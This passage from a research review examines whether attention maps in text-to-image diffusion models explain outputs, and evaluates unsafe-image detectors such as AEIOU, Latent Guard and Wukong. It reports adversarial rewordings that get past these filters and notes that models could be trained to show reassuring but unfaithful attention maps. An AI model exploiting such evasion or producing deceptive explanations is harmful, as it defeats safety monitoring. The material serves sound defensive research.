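The probes found traces of colour in the map of "car" as well as in the map of the colour word. The text encoder may be the reason. CLIP processes a prompt from left to right, so the vector for "car" can carry information from "red" before it, while the vector for "a" is the same whatever colour follows. Averaged over all ten colours and 16 layers, the accuracy Liu and colleagues report is about 0.32 for "car" and about 0.12, close to guessing, for "a". The figure for "car" is rough, since the individual scores appear to be based on only five to twelve test images per colour.

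Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured this leakage by intervening on the encoder's output. They encoded the full prompt, kept the vectors of one or a few tokens, and replaced the rest with vectors from an empty prompt made of padding. The image model then generated a picture from the result, and a vision-language model judged what the picture showed. Its judgments agreed well with those of human judges on a sample. They prefer this method to a probe because probes can exploit spurious correlations, whereas a change in the picture shows that the image model used the information.

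The main results are for FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast version of FLUX.1, with 1,053 prompts. Meaning was spread unevenly across the tokens of a word or phrase. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and the vector for "lic" alone is enough to produce a pelican, while the vectors for the other two are not. In 89% of cases, at least one token could stand for the whole word or phrase. Removing the tokens that could not do so reduced the rate of wrong images from 16.5% to 13%. Averaging over all the tokens of a phrase, a natural way to build its heat map, may therefore mix an informative map with several useless ones.

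Information leaked between separate words or phrases in only about 11% of 15,950 pairs. In "a green dog", for example, the vector for "dog" carried no visible trace of green. The two models' different text encoders may explain why "car" did carry traces of colour.

When leakage does occur, it can change what a word means. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produces a pool table. In "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the zebra becomes a pedestrian crossing. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which the context makes the right meaning clear but the model still gets it wrong. In 93% of them, the wrong meaning was already present in the encoder's output, before the first denoising step.

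They then repaired these prompts in the encoder's output. To fix the zebra, they encoded "standing zebra" on its own and put those vectors into the full prompt. For comparison they used RAG-Diffusion, which confines each item's attention to its own box in the picture. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced the wrong meaning:

| Model | No repair | Attention confined to boxes | Clean word vectors |
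|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 94% | 43% | 14% |

Confining attention helped, but replacing the vectors helped considerably more. The rates apply only to prompts chosen because models misread them, so they don't show how common such errors are. The results do show a limit of heat maps, since the map for "zebra" could outline the pedestrian crossing perfectly without showing that the word's meaning had changed. A safety monitor that looks up regions by word would likewise miss the change when a harmless word takes on an unsafe meaning from its context.

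### Bringing back a missing object

Editing starts from a picture that already contains the object, but in *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) studied cases where the model leaves an object out, such as when a prompt for a cat and a frog yields only a cat. They call this catastrophic neglect and attribute it to the design of cross-attention, which makes every image position distribute its attention among the tokens but doesn't guarantee that each token receives strong attention somewhere.

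Their method checks for neglected tokens while Stable Diffusion 1.4 is generating. It averages the 16 × 16 cross-attention maps over layers and heads, leaves out the start-of-text token, which always attracts a lot of attention, and rescales the rest with another softmax. It then smooths each map slightly. For each subject s, such as "cat" or "frog", the loss depends on the brightest cell of its map A_s, and the overall loss is that of the worst-served subject:

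L_s = 1 − max(A_s), L = max over s of L_s

If the brightest cell is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.1 for "frog", the losses are 0.4 and 0.9, so L is 0.9 and the method works on the frog. Next it calculates how a small change in the noisy latent z would alter the loss, and moves the latent in the direction that reduces it:

z′ = z − α · ∇L

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and α sets the size of the move. The model then runs the denoising step from z′. If the frog's brightest cell later rises to 0.7, the cat has the larger loss and becomes the target.

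One small update per step is sometimes too little, so at steps 1, 11 and 21 the method repeats the update until every subject's highest attention value reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, or until it has tried 20 times. The thresholds rise gradually because many large updates at once can push the latent outside the range the model was trained on, which ruins the image. All updates stop after 25 of the 50 steps, because by then the objects' positions are set and later changes mostly add visible flaws.

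Chefer and colleagues tested 276 prompts, each naming two things, with 64 seeds per prompt. An image-captioning model described every picture, and CLIP measured how similar the captions were to the prompt. In a separate study, 65 people chose the best of four methods for a sample of 30 prompts:

| Prompts | Caption similarity, Stable Diffusion | Caption similarity, Attend-and-Excite | Votes for Attend-and-Excite |
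|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 0.767 | 0.806 | 91% |
| An animal and an object | 0.793 | 0.830 | 78% |
| Two objects | 0.765 | 0.811 | 77% |

CLIP's score for the more neglected of the two subjects also rose by at least 7% over plain Stable Diffusion. None of these measures shows how often both objects appeared, which would be the most useful number. Still, the votes are lopsided enough to leave little doubt that the method works. Generation was slower, taking 9.7 to 15.4 seconds instead of 5.6. Unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, could also look less realistic.

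The method of changing attention matters. Chefer and colleagues tested Prompt-to-Prompt on 20 prompts of each type, multiplying the attention maps of the subject words by a factor above 1. This often failed to restore the missing object, and the score for the neglected subject was at least 5% lower than with Attend-and-Excite. Multiplication strengthens a word where it already has some attention, but a missing object has no region of its own in the image, and Attend-and-Excite can create one by changing the latent.

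The method can easily satisfy its loss without generating a complete object. Without smoothing, it sometimes concentrated high attention for "crown" in a single cell on a rabbit's head and produced no proper crown, or produced a dog-like silhouette instead of a whole dog. Smoothing makes this less common by forcing neighbouring cells to have high attention too. These failures show that high attention is not sufficient for an object to appear, so a safety system that flagged high-attention cells could raise false alarms. Lowering attention, as some safety methods do for unsafe words, might have the opposite problem and leave a recognisable remnant of the object.

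Chefer and colleagues also compare the maps before and after the correction. When the frog is missing from the picture, the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant areas, and they call such maps misleading. After the correction, the maps for both animals highlight the right areas. They conclude that the corrected maps are faithful explanations, but a match with the picture only makes a map plausible. The comparison still implies that heat maps are least reliable for the failures they should help to diagnose.

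### Removing a word from the prompt

Deleting a word is another way to test its influence. Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, record how much each token contributes in each attention head of Stable Diffusion, then remove one word and generate again with the same seed. Their "spike score" measures how far each head's distribution of contributions moves, so a large score means the head responds strongly to the missing word. They report that heads specialise and that the pattern changes over the denoising steps.

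Despite the title, this experiment changes the prompt, not the attention maps. Deleting a word removes its key and value vectors, may change the vectors the encoder gives other words, and redistributes the attention it received among the remaining tokens. In the toy example with "cat", "on" and "grass", deleting "on" raises the weight of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.88 even if the other scores stay the same, so a head's attention can shift because of the softmax alone.

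The spike score is a reasonable guide to where the network reacts, but showing that a particular head caused the change in the picture would require keeping the full prompt and altering only that head.

### How much an intervention can prove

There is good evidence that attention affects layout and the presence of objects, since the bicycle did not become a car and the frog appeared when its attention was raised. Both experiments kept the seed fixed, so different starting noise cannot explain the change. But pushing attention to an unusual value shows what attention can do, and is weaker evidence of how much a normal image depends on it.

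Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, approached this from the other side by removing attention. At each step and in each head of a chosen layer of Stable Diffusion 3, they found the token that received the most attention on average:

m_j = (1/N) · Σ A_ij, summed over all N positions i

In the middle layer, the top token received about 9.5% of all attention, compared with 0.02% if attention were split evenly over the roughly 4,400 tokens. Wu and Summa subtracted 10,000 from this token's score before the softmax, which reduces its attention weight to almost zero. They repeated this for 553 prompts with matched seeds.

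Cutting off these tokens visibly changed the pictures, about six times as much as cutting off the same number of random tokens. The pictures still matched their prompts as well as before, with an average change in CLIP score of −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). A model trained on human preferences gave slightly lower scores, by 0.002, only when the top five tokens were removed. A token can therefore attract a lot of attention and affect how the picture looks without being needed for the picture to match the prompt.

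CLIP could miss some of the damage, since it can give a high score to a picture of a cat for the prompt "a cat and a dog", as Chefer and colleagues point out. Wu and Summa also did not establish which words the top tokens stood for. Most were in early text positions, but they may have been padding or other tokens with little meaning. The result rules out using the amount of attention as a measure of importance, but it does not show that a model can draw a cat without attending to "cat".

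An intervention on attention maps can work even if the maps don't fully explain the result, because other parts of the computation change too. Attend-and-Excite shifts the latent until the map looks right, and the new latent also changes self-attention and everything else the network computes from then on. Prompt-to-Prompt sets the maps directly, but the new content comes through the value vectors. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues examined the path from the value vectors to the layer's output and found that it encodes concepts in a small number of directions, which an attention map does not show.

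For safety work, this means lowering the attention on an unsafe word may remove the unsafe content even if the word's attention map poorly explains how the content arose. It also means the content can return by another route, such as a neighbouring word that has absorbed the same meaning.

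## Whether attention weights can count as explanations

Doubts about attention began with text classifiers, models that sort documents into categories. Such a model might give each word in a film review an attention weight and use the weighted average to classify the review as favourable or unfavourable. Developers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the classification. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether this was justified.

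### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled a trained model's attention weights 100 times for each text, kept the rest of the model fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For one scathing review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", and the model scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of only 0.006.

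They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. Every dataset contained many texts with alternatives like this. They argued that if two very different heat maps fit the same output, it is misleading to present either one as the reason for it.

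Hospital notes were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words determined it. An openly worded request for nudity may resemble these notes, but an adversarial prompt spreads its meaning over words that look harmless.

Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asking only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect, but in 84 to 90% of cases neither removal changed the decision, even though most of the models spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences.

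Serrano and Smith also removed inputs one at a time until the decision changed. Removing them in order of gradient, meaning how much a tiny change in each attention weight would affect the decision, often took fewer removals than removing them in order of attention. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

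Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's attention weights can't vary freely, because they are computed from parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand, one text at a time, shows that other weights can produce the same output, but not that any trained model would produce those weights. The average review in one of the datasets has 179 tokens, so 179 weights feed into a single number, and many combinations are bound to give the same result. Finding a second explanation also doesn't show that the first is false.

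Their experiments support part of this reply. On one set of news articles, a model that weighted all words equally had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 with learned attention. Swapping the learned weights on such a task proves little, because the model performs almost as well without them. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) likewise warns that results from text classification may not carry over to tasks such as translation.

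Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models that imitated the original predictions with different attention weights, although these weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new weights were useful, they passed them to a simpler classifier that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. On notes about anaemia, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

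The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Learned attention weights usually contain information about which words matter, but different weights can often produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say these alternatives should concern anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation.

### What a map leaves out

A heat map of attention weights omits the value vectors, which can reverse the ranking of the tokens. In the toy example, "cat" had a weight of 0.67 and "grass" a weight of 0.09. Suppose the value vector for "cat" has a length of 0.1 and the one for "grass" a length of 5. "Cat" then contributes a vector of length 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067, and "grass" one of length 0.09 × 5 = 0.45. "Grass" contributes nearly seven times as much as "cat", even though the heat map highlights "cat".

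In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the product of attention weight and vector length in the trained language model BERT. The tokens that separate passages of text received very large weights but had short vectors, so they contributed little. For these tokens, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. In a model that translates German into English, the products also matched words with their translations better than the weights did, with an error rate of 25.0% in the best layer compared with 29.8% for the weights. This is consistent with *ConceptAttention*, which found an advantage for attention outputs over raw weights in FLUX.

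Neither a weight nor a length has a sign, so neither indicates whether a token pushes towards the output or against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, call this direction polarity. Their test removes the input with the largest weight, x*, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*

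If ΔC is negative, the model became more confident in its answer when x*, the most highlighted input, was removed, so x* had counted against that answer. One review in the study praised the service but called something "horrible garbage". The model judged the review negative, but attention could not show that the complaint supported this judgment while the praise counted against it.

The table gives the share of cases in which the top input had the wrong polarity. In the last column, the model answers questions about photographs, and the inputs are regions of each photograph.

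| Score used to rank inputs | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Multiplying the attention weight by the length of the vector does not solve the problem. This method still had error rates of about 40% on some of the photograph models. Errors also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, which is a concern for image generators with dozens of layers.

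In an image prompt, the word "clothed" could receive strong attention from the part of the image showing a person's body while making nudity less likely. Negative prompts, which list things the user does not want, show this more clearly. The sampler subtracts the prediction it makes from the negative prompt, so strong attention to "blood" during that prediction pushes the picture away from blood.

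A map also covers only one layer, and each layer adds its output to features that are already there. This addition is called a skip connection. If the existing vector at a position has a length of 20, a contribution of 0.45 may hardly matter. A method called attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes, tries to account for both omissions by combining the maps of L layers:

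Ã = product over all layers of (A + I) / 2

Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which stands for the features that the skip connection carries forward. A weight of 0.19 for "cat" therefore counts as 0.095 in that layer. Rollout needs a square matrix, so it suits joint attention better than the U-Net's separate cross-attention. It also assumes that half of the information takes the skip connection, and it still ignores the value vectors.

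In a U-Net, self-attention can carry content from where a word introduced it to other parts of the image. The word's cross-attention map does not show this movement.

The text encoder also mixes information between words before the image model receives the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) point out in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* that a weight on an encoded word refers to the word in its context, not to the word alone. Jain and Wallace found evidence that this matters. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 when the encoder mixed words and 0.65 when it did not.

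*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) proposed training the encoder to keep each word's vector close to its original meaning. Chrysostomou and Aletras instead gave each word an added score that doesn't depend on context. They measured how often removing the top-ranked word changed the model's decision. In models with dot-product attention, the best version of their method raised this share from 8.2% to 12.6% when they ranked words by attention weight times gradient, and from 6.9% to 12.2% when they used the gradient alone. With attention weights alone, the share fell slightly, from 5.4% to 4.8%. These results come from text classifiers, but the text encoders of image models mix meanings too, as the zebra that became a pedestrian crossing shows.

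### Which objections apply to image generators

Some objections to treating attention weights as explanations are weaker for image generators. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, text reaches the image only through cross-attention. If every token had the same weight everywhere, each cross-attention layer would add the same text vector at every position, and different words could not act in different places. The finding that some classifiers work equally well without learned attention therefore doesn't apply here.

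An image generator's attention maps are also spatial. A classifier reduces its weights to one number, but a generator uses a separate row of weights for each position in the image, so shuffling the rows could disrupt the layout. A safety check, however, reduces the image to a single value, safe or unsafe. Moving a nude figure to the left doesn't change the fact that the image contains nudity, so very different maps can lead to the same verdict.

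Even within one layer, different weights can give exactly the same output. Suppose the weight of each token j changes by a small amount δ_j. The output at that position stays the same if

Σ δ_j = 0 and Σ δ_j v_j = 0

where v_j is the token's value vector. With n tokens and d entries per value vector, these are d + 1 equations in n unknowns. FLUX has 1,536 tokens for a small image and 128 entries per head, which leaves at least 1,536 − 129 = 1,407 independent ways to alter a row of weights without changing that head's output. The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter still applies, since the model computed one particular row, but the output alone cannot reveal which one.

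A classifier usually computes its attention once per text, but a diffusion model recomputes it at every denoising step, so no single attention map can explain a whole image. The order of the steps helps separate cause from effect, because an object that forms at step 20 cannot have caused the attention at step 5. Both may still share a cause, such as the starting noise.

Researchers can also overwrite an attention map and generate the picture again, as the editing experiments did. This gives direct evidence that the map affects the picture, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about classifiers also applies, because the model might never compute the new map by itself.

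Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, compared heat maps with the effects of changing the prompt in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They started with real photographs and captions, worked backwards to the noise that would reproduce each photograph, and generated it again with one word missing or replaced. As an alternative to attention they used conditional mutual information, which measures how much a word y adds to the rest of the prompt, c. For pixel j it is

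i_j = ½ ∫ E[(ε̂(x_α | c) − ε̂(x_α | y, c))_j²] dα

Here ε̂ is the network's noise prediction, x_α is the image at noise level α, and E is the average over random noise. The formula adds up, over all noise levels, how much the prediction changes when the word is present.

A heat map could highlight an object even when deleting its word from the caption did not change the image. For example, deleting "bed" from a caption about a woman in a hospital had no effect, presumably because the other words already implied a bed. Across images, conditional mutual information predicted the size of the change much better than attention did. Within an image, both measures tracked the change well when it was local, with correlations in one example of 0.73 for conditional mutual information and 0.77 for attention. When one word altered the whole picture, the correlations could fall to 0.25 for conditional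 mutual information and −0.21 for attention.

The comparison favours conditional mutual information, because calculating it already involves leaving the word out. Deleting a word is also an imperfect test of whether the model used it, since other words may take over its role. In the same study, attention outlined objects slightly better than conditional mutual information, with a mean IoU of 34.5 against 32.3, but was worse at predicting the effects of deleting a word. This is a good reason not to treat segmentation scores as evidence of faithfulness.

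### What each use requires

A forecast needs only a correlation that holds on new cases. *Diffusion Probe* uses early attention maps to predict the quality of the finished image, and this can work whether or not the maps explain that quality. Even the misleading maps of neglected objects could help predict that those objects will be missing.

To test whether attention maps can predict blood in an image, for example, researchers would train a detector on some prompts and evaluate it on others, including adversarial ones, using a threshold fixed in advance. They should also generate many images from each prompt. Suppose 30 of 100 seeds for one prompt produce blood. A detector that only recognises the words gives all 100 images the same score, so its AUC within that prompt is 0.5. The same detector could still reach 0.95 over a mixture of violent and harmless prompts. Only the AUC within prompts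 shows whether the attention maps add anything to a prompt filter.

For attention weights to guide a repair, changing them must have a specific causal effect on the image. To test this, researchers would keep the prompt and seed fixed, lower the attention to "blood", and have people judge, without knowing which version they are viewing, whether the blood is gone and the rest of the picture is intact. They should first check that the attention changed as intended. In language models, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) verified that 16 to 24% of the attention had moved before testing whether behaviour changed. A control run should lower the attention to other words by the same amount. If blood disappears just as often in the control, the attention map did not show where to intervene. Harmless prompts, such as one for a blood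 orange, would reveal unwanted side effects.

An audit needs faithfulness if it uses the maps as evidence of why a picture is safe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition that auditors can check. It has two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions to within a tolerance ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for those interventions.

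To apply this to blood, an auditor would first fix a rule for converting attention weights into predicted effects, because the weights alone don't specify them. Suppose the rule predicts that removing "crimson" will lower the share of images with blood from 80% to 30%, but the measured share is 70%. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the attention map fails because the error is 40 points. The auditor would repeat this for many words, heads and seeds, checking both the direction and size of each effect.

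The validity condition is hard to meet in current image generators. Removing the whole prompt probably meets it, because training for classifier-free guidance randomly drops prompts. Removing a word may meet it if the shorter prompt still reads naturally. Doubling one word's attention, or erasing it in a single head, does not meet it unless the developer trained the model to handle such changes.

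An auditor also has to look for counterexamples, such as bloody images in which no word for blood received much attention. People's approval of the heat maps is not enough, because a convincing explanation can be unfaithful, as Chrysostomou and Aletras note. A developer could also train a model to produce reassuring maps. Tutek and Šnajder cite work showing that text classifiers can learn to keep attention away from chosen words while remaining accurate, which would hide the real basis of their decisions.

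## Forecasting unsafe images from the prompt and the first steps

The earliest forecast uses only the vectors that the text encoder computes from the prompt. It takes little extra compute, because the generator uses these vectors anyway. A forecast made after a few denoising steps requires more compute but can take the seed into account. Researchers have built detectors of both kinds, and the best reported scores are very high. Some of these scores measure how well a detector forecasts unsafe images, but others measure only how well it recognises suspicious prompts.

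### Checking the encoded prompt

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual list of banned words with a list of banned concepts, such as "murder". A small network compares the encoded prompt with each encoded concept, giving more weight to the words in the prompt that relate to the concept. The system blocks the prompt if the two resulting vectors are close enough for any concept on the list. The operator can add or remove concepts without retraining the network.

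For training, a language model wrote prompts about each concept and then a harmless version of each prompt. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". The network learned to place the first prompt near "murder" and the second far from it. Without the harmless prompts, AUC on prompts that used a synonym for the concept fell from 0.914 to 0.607.

With them, Latent Guard reached an AUC of 0.985 on prompts that named a listed concept and 0.908 on reworded prompts. Both tests used CoPro, the researchers' own dataset of 226,104 prompts. AUC was only 0.749 on a mix of harmless COCO captions and I2P, a set of 4,703 unsafe prompts written by real users.

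*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues against using the text encoder's final output to detect unsafe prompts, because it combines the outputs of many attention heads. In CLIP, a sentence about a woman on a beach and the same sentence about a naked woman can have similar final vectors. Some individual heads separate harmless and unsafe prompts much more clearly than the final output does. One head separated violent and hateful prompts from harmless ones but not sexual prompts, while another separated sexual and hateful prompts but not violent ones.

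AEIOU records the output c of every head at the last token, the only one in CLIP with access to the whole prompt. For each head, the method then computes an unsafe direction with a standard technique called linear discriminant analysis:

u = S⁻¹ (μ_unsafe − μ_safe)

The two μ are the head's average outputs for unsafe and safe training prompts, and S measures how much the outputs vary within each group. Suppose a head's output has two entries, and the averages differ by 2 in both. If the first entry has a variance of 1 within the groups and the second a variance of 4, then u = (2, 0.5), so the entry that varies less gets four times the weight.

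The score of a new prompt is the extent of each head's output along its unsafe direction, averaged over all L layers and H heads per layer:

score = (1 / LH) · Σ ⟨c, u⟩ / ‖u‖

AEIOU blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the training prompts.

Wang and colleagues collected more than 35,000 prompts, trained AEIOU on 2,000 of them and tested it on the rest. AEIOU flagged 98.3% of the unsafe prompts and only 0.85% of the safe ones. Its AUC was 0.999, compared with 0.758 for Latent Guard on the same test. AEIOU took 0.64 milliseconds per prompt.

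The researchers also checked whether the unsafe directions affect the picture. Of 100 explicit prompts, 87 produced an unsafe image, and 5 did after the researchers deleted the words that AEIOU scored highest. Gradually subtracting the unsafe direction from the encoder's hidden states also made unsafe images rarer, though it often lowered image quality. The subtraction experiment is more informative, because deleting the word "naked" would reduce nudity no matter how the detector had found it.

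The detector is harder to evade than a word list, but attackers can still get past it. When they had a copy of the encoder and knew how AEIOU worked, rewording still produced an unsafe image for 28 of 100 target prompts, compared with 75 without AEIOU. Adding 25 of the successful rewordings to the training data cut the number from 28 to 6.

An AUC of 0.999 is suspiciously high, and so is AEIOU's performance with very little training data. Trained on five unsafe and five safe prompts, it caught 91.7% of unsafe prompts and flagged 2.8% of safe ones. All the safe prompts were plain COCO captions, and Wang and colleagues had removed every caption with a sensitive word. Most of the unsafe prompts came from users of image generators, web forums or automated rewording. A detector could therefore separate the two groups partly by style.

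### The ceiling on a prompt-only forecast

Whether an image is unsafe depends on the seed as well as the prompt, so a forecast from the prompt alone cannot always be right. Liu and colleagues, who built Wukong, a detector that runs during generation, also created Wukong-Demons, a dataset of 7,640 prompts that a language model wrote for seven categories of unsafe content. They generated ten images from each prompt with SDXL, using different seeds, and labelled every image. Overall, 54.29% of the images were unsafe, but 90.26% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. On average, those prompts produced unsafe images for about 6 of their 10 seeds.

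Consider a prompt that is unsafe under exactly 6 of 10 seeds. A filter that always blocks it is wrong about the 4 safe images, and a filter that always allows it is wrong about the 6 unsafe ones. The best fixed verdict is therefore wrong 4 times in 10, however well the filter handles language. In general, if a share p of a prompt's images is unsafe, no prompt-only filter can have an error rate below

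min(p, 1 − p)

on that prompt.

The best accuracy any prompt filter could reach on the whole dataset's images is between 64% and 96%, but the two published percentages don't determine the exact figure. It would be 64% if every prompt that ever failed did so for about 6 seeds in 10, and 96% if each of those prompts gave either one unsafe image or ten.

Liu and colleagues also tested on COCO captions, which should almost always give safe images and so raise the ceiling on accuracy from the prompt alone. If half the test images came from such captions, that ceiling would be between 82 and 98%. OpenAI's moderation model, the best text filter in the study, classified 76% correctly, so on that mix the seed alone could not explain all its errors.

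Some of the apparent variation between seeds may also come from how the images were labelled. In the published example, a suggestive prompt about fingers on bare skin produced two pictures of hands. GPT-4o-mini, the vision-language model that labelled the images, marked one as safe and the other as sexual because it showed the hands in an intimate way. Another judge might have given both the same label.

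The ceiling also depends on the generator, because a prompt that gives unsafe images with one model may be harmless with another. With SDXL, 32% of the images from I2P prompts were unsafe. *InGuard* (2026), a study from Alibaba, ran I2P's sexual prompts through five recent open models, and only 3 to 16% produced a pornographic image. A filter that blocked all these prompts would stop 5 to 30 acceptable images for every pornographic one.

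### How Wukong uses the first ten steps

Wukong makes its forecast after generation has begun, so its input depends on the seed. It lets SDXL complete nine denoising steps and most of the tenth, up to the last cross-attention layer of the U-Net. It then processes the image features from that point in four stages:

1. The CLIP text encoder turns seven words into vectors, one for each unsafe category. Single words replace longer category names, such as "wound" for self-harm.
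2. The key weights of the U-Net's last cross-attention layer transform the concept vectors, and its query weights transform the image features. Comparing the two gives every concept a score at every image position.
3. A softmax turns each concept's scores into weights over the image positions. These weights average a new set of value vectors, computed from the image, into one vector per concept.
4. A small trained network converts each of the seven vectors into a probability. If the highest probability exceeds 0.5, generation stops.

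Like *ConceptAttention*, Wukong can look for concepts that the prompt never mentions. It does not use the attention maps of the prompt's own words. Its softmax divides each concept's attention among the image positions, whereas the U-Net's softmax divides each position's attention among the words.

Wukong's maps cannot show that a concept is absent. If "violence" scores 2 at one position and 0 at another, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and scores of −3 and −5 give the same weights. The map only selects a region, and the value vectors from that region have to show whether it contains violence.

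For their tests, Liu and colleagues generated one image per prompt with a random seed and labelled the finished picture. They trained Wukong only on the training part of Wukong-Demons, along with harmless captions. These are the AUC scores:

| Detector | Wukong-Demons | I2P | CoPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard (prompt only) | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.744 |
| AEIOU (prompt only) | 0.742 | 0.681 | 0.722 |
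| OpenAI moderation (prompt only) | 0.783 | 0.818 | 0.838 |
| Wukong, attention replaced by averaging | 0.865 | 0.805 | 0.849 |
| Wukong | 0.955 | 0.877 | 0.936 |

On three sets of reworded prompts, Wukong scored between 0.83 and 0.92. AEIOU scored between 0.40 and 0.42 and Latent Guard between 0.35 and 0.38, both worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues had found that AEIOU flagged about 99% of prompts from the same three sources. The two studies measured different things, so both results can hold if a filter flags nearly every reworded prompt but can't tell which ones will produce an unsafe image.

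Stopping at step 10 took about 1.9 seconds, compared with more than 10 for a full run and an image check.

### How much the attention stage adds

Liu and colleagues removed parts of Wukong one at a time to see what each contributes. Removing attention lowered AUC on Wukong-Demons from 0.955 to 0.865. Without attention, the value vectors of all positions count equally, so the concept words no longer select a region. Attention clearly helps, but much of the signal is already present in the image features. Removing the feed-forward layers that process the concept vectors had a larger effect, lowering AUC to 0.781.

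On Wukong-Demons, even the version without attention beat all the text filters. On I2P, that version scored slightly below OpenAI's moderation model, which had only the prompt, but adding the attention stage raised the score above it.

The image features also depend on the prompt, because they pass through many cross-attention layers before Wukong collects them, and each layer adds content from the prompt. The latent is still pure noise at step 1, yet Wukong's AUC already exceeded 0.7 on all three test sets. The text filters in the table scored between 0.62 and 0.84, so a score just above 0.7 at step 1 could come almost entirely from the prompt. Performance then improved and peaked within the first ten steps, which suggests that the features gain information about the particular picture.

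Two further tests would show how much Wukong depends on the seed. The first would measure AUC among images from the same prompt, where recognising words in the prompt cannot help. Wukong-Demons has ten labelled images per prompt and would suit this test well, but the published scores use only one image per prompt. The second would train a text classifier on the same image labels. Wukong was trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels and scored against them, whereas OpenAI's moderation model was used as released, without training on those labels. Part of Wukong's lead may therefore come from having learned how GPT-4o-mini labels images.

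Liu and colleagues checked the image labels with a second model, OpenAI's moderation model, and reviewed about 10% of the images by hand, mainly those on which the two models disagreed. They found high agreement with the final labels. This process catches disputed cases but not errors that both models share.

The training and test prompts also resemble each other. The language model wrote 20 prompts around each concept word, following one template, and a random split would put prompts for the same word in both sets. The I2P score of 0.877 is a better guide to performance on new prompts, because people wrote the I2P prompts. CoPro is a weaker check, since Liu and colleagues modelled their prompt-writing method on it.

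### Forecasts from predicted noise

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents In-Generation Detection (IGD), which uses predicted noise instead of attention. IGD gives a small classifier the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50.

Predicted noise contains information about the picture, because rearranging the formula for the noisy mixture gives an estimate of the clean latent:

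x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) decodes this estimate into a picture partway through generation to check it for unsafe content. Early estimates are unreliable because they magnify errors in the predicted noise. If ᾱ_t is 0.04, the divisor √ᾱ_t is 0.2, and any error becomes almost five times as large.

Yang and colleagues trained IGD on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 COCO captions. It correctly classified 90.96% of new prompts from the same two sources and 93.94% of prompts in a test with reworded sexual prompts, although it was not trained on any reworded prompts. The paper's main result, 92.45%, is the average of the two. When set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, IGD also flagged 26% of the safe ones in the first test and 7% in the second, or 16.78% on average.

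These tests labelled every I2P prompt unsafe and every COCO caption safe, whatever the picture looked like. If a third of the I2P prompts gave an unsafe image, as with SDXL, a detector that forecast every picture perfectly would flag only that third and score about 66%, far below IGD's 92.45%. IGD's score therefore measures how well it recognises a type of prompt from the noise.

IGD's accuracy at different steps also suggests that it does not rely on the emerging picture. A classifier that did should be least accurate at step 5, when the picture is least formed, but IGD's accuracy was 91.0% at step 5, 80.8% at step 15 and 90.3% at step 50.

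### Subtracting the run without a prompt

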